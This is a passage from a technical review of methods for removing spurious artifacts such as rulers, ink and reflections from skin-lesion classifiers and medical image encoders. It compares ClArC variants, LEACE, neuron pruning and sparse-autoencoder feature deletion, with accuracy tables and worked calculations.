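| ResNet-18 | Artifact condition | 83.0 | 82.1 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Both conditions | 83.0 | 80.4 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16 | None | 79.5 | 78.6 | 20.1 |
| VGG-16 | P-ClArC | 63.8 | 76.8 | 56.8 |
| VGG-16 | Class condition | 78.2 | 78.6 | 47.7 |
| VGG-16 | Artifact condition | 79.2 | 82.1 | 27.6 |
| VGG-16 | Both conditions | 79.2 | 83.9 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 85.3 | 83.9 | 57.9 |
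| EfficientNet-B0 | P-ClArC | 51.5 | 60.7 | 51.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Class condition | 78.6 | 58.9 | 65.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Artifact condition | 83.5 | 60.7 | 59.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Both conditions | 84.4 | 58.9 | 63.0 |

P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by 16 to 34 points. On EfficientNet-B0, clean accuracy fell to 51.5%, with an average F1 score of 8.5%. A network that gave every image the same diagnosis would get the same scores if that diagnosis were right for 51.5% of the images. The F1 for that diagnosis would be 2 × 0.515/1.515 = 0.68, the other seven would score zero, and the average over all eight would be 8.5%.

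The conditional versions prevented nearly all of this damage. Clean accuracy stayed within 2 points of the unedited network, except on EfficientNet-B0 with the class condition, where it fell by 6.7 points.

The conditional edits also removed less of the artifact's effect. On VGG-16, P-ClArC raised accuracy on images with pasted reflections by 37 points, compared with 28 for R-ClArC with the class condition and 7.5 with the artifact condition. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to conditions that fail to trigger, and the pasted reflections may have been harder to detect than the real ones used to train the detectors. They write that R-ClArC beats the unedited network on every architecture. This is true of the class condition, but with the artifact condition, ResNet-18 scored 3.9 points lower than the unedited network.

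All the figures for real artifacts come from the same 56 images, so most differences in that column amount to a few photographs. The exception is EfficientNet-B0, which classified 47 of the 56 correctly before correction and 33 or 34 after any of the edits. Some of that loss may come from removing the shortcut, since stickers tend to appear with moles and a network that relies on them will classify moles with stickers correctly. But the edits could also have removed useful information, because a conditional edit still changes every image that meets its condition. In the two-number example, a lesion with white patches and a real reflection moves from (1, 1) to (0.26, 0.01), so the correction removes most of the signal for the patches along with the reflection.

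Neither the class condition nor the artifact condition was reliably better. With the synthetic birds and the green box, the class condition didn't help ResNet-18, and clean accuracy stayed at 40.1%. The network correctly predicted the second class for birds of that class, but this triggered the projection, which pushed them into the first class. The artifact condition brought accuracy to 97.6% on clean images and 97.0% on images with the box. On skin lesions with pasted reflections, the class condition did better on all three networks.

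The class condition also depends on the dataset. Bareeva and colleagues found that skin markers are associated with harmless lesions in ISIC 2019, but ink made the network that Winkler and colleagues tested raise more false alarms for melanoma. Removing the marker direction only when the network predicts a mole would leave those false alarms in place, because they are melanoma predictions.

### From single classifiers to shared skin encoders

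The ClArC results on ISIC come from VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 networks trained to classify skin lesions. Dermatology now also has shared encoders. According to *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), MONET adapts CLIP to more than 100,000 captioned medical images, and DermLIP learned from a million image-text pairs. *DermAgent* (2026) describes an assistant that combines seven specialist tools, one of which uses DermLIP as a zero-shot classifier to rank diagnoses. If DermLIP's embeddings linked rulers to melanoma, that ranking could pass the link on to the assistant.

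Dyslexify worked inside one skin encoder, WhyLesionCLIP, but its target was misleading printed text, so the result says little about rulers, stickers or ink.

#### Which ClArC methods would transfer

A-ClArC and RR-ClArC retrain the layers above the CAV. If the CAV lies in a shared embedding, each downstream team owns those layers and would have to repeat the correction for its own classifier. P-ClArC gives a fixed map that a provider could apply once for everyone. With a pattern-based CAV, P-ClArC is the same kind of projection as SAL, which did more damage to language models than LEACE. Bareeva and colleagues name LEACE as a candidate for conditional use.

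The class condition wouldn't transfer to an encoder, because an encoder doesn't predict a diagnosis. The artifact condition would, since a detector can run on the embedding, but every edited image would end up with exactly the same component along $v$, while the others keep their natural spread. Both groups can have the same average, so a new linear probe would gain little from this difference. A new neural network classifier could learn that the exact value marks an image that had a ruler.

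Estimating the direction would also be harder for some artifacts than for others. Wegley and colleagues counted more than five times as many ISIC 2019 images with ruler marks as with ink. For a 768-dimensional embedding, the formula for LEACE's estimation error gives about 0.26 for rulers and 1.3 for ink, both far above the error of the CelebA erasers. Fitting the direction within each diagnosis, as TC-LEACE does, would leave fewer images for each estimate.

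#### Text prompts and sparse features

An engineer could use DermLIP's text encoder to edit without labels by projecting the embedding of "a ruler beside the lesion" out of the embeddings of the diagnosis prompts, as Chuang and colleagues did with backgrounds. This would change only zero-shot rankings like the one in DermAgent. It could also remove evidence of cancer if the encoder places captions that mention a ruler closer to melanoma than to other diagnoses.

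Pruning individual neurons is another option, but it helped little in one skin-lesion classifier. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) pruned the 40 of 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded to red skin, plasters or rulers. When the researchers added plasters, rulers or a reddish tint to clean test images, the pruned model was only slightly less sensitive to these changes than the original. Adding red still lowered its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%.

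Single neurons may be the wrong unit, since they often mix several concepts. Sparse autoencoders try to separate the mixture. *Glyph* (2026) describes one for clinical embeddings. A first matrix turns the embedding $x$ into a longer list of feature scores, and the autoencoder keeps only the $K$ highest and sets the rest to zero. A second matrix, $W_{\text{dec}}$, rebuilds the embedding from the scores $z$ that remain:

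$$\hat{x} = z\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Keeping so few scores encourages each feature to stand for one concept.

If one feature responded to rulers, with score $z_k$ and direction $d_k$, an engineer could replace the embedding $x$ with $x - z_kd_k$. The score is zero for most images, so the edit would leave them unchanged, as the artifact condition does, but without a separate detector. It would also subtract more from images with more prominent rulers. Subtracting from the original embedding is safer than using the rebuilt one, which leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

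*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information from medical image embeddings sparse features preserve. The features explained up to 94.1% of the variation in the embeddings, and ten of them were enough to recover up to 87.8% of performance on downstream tasks. Deleting one ruler feature might therefore reduce performance only slightly, unless it is among the ten that a diagnosis relies on. These figures don't measure whether deleting a feature removes an artifact.

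Feature splitting could make the deletion incomplete. *Glyph* notes that standard autoencoders of this kind tend to learn only fine-grained features, so "ruler" might be split into separate features for white scales, black scales and scales at the edge of the frame. Deleting only one would leave the others for a classifier to use. The autoencoder in *Glyph* counters this by using its first features for broad concepts and later ones for finer distinctions. A test on a skin encoder would need to paste several kinds of ruler onto the same lesions, delete the suspected features, and check both the diagnosis and a new probe for rulers.
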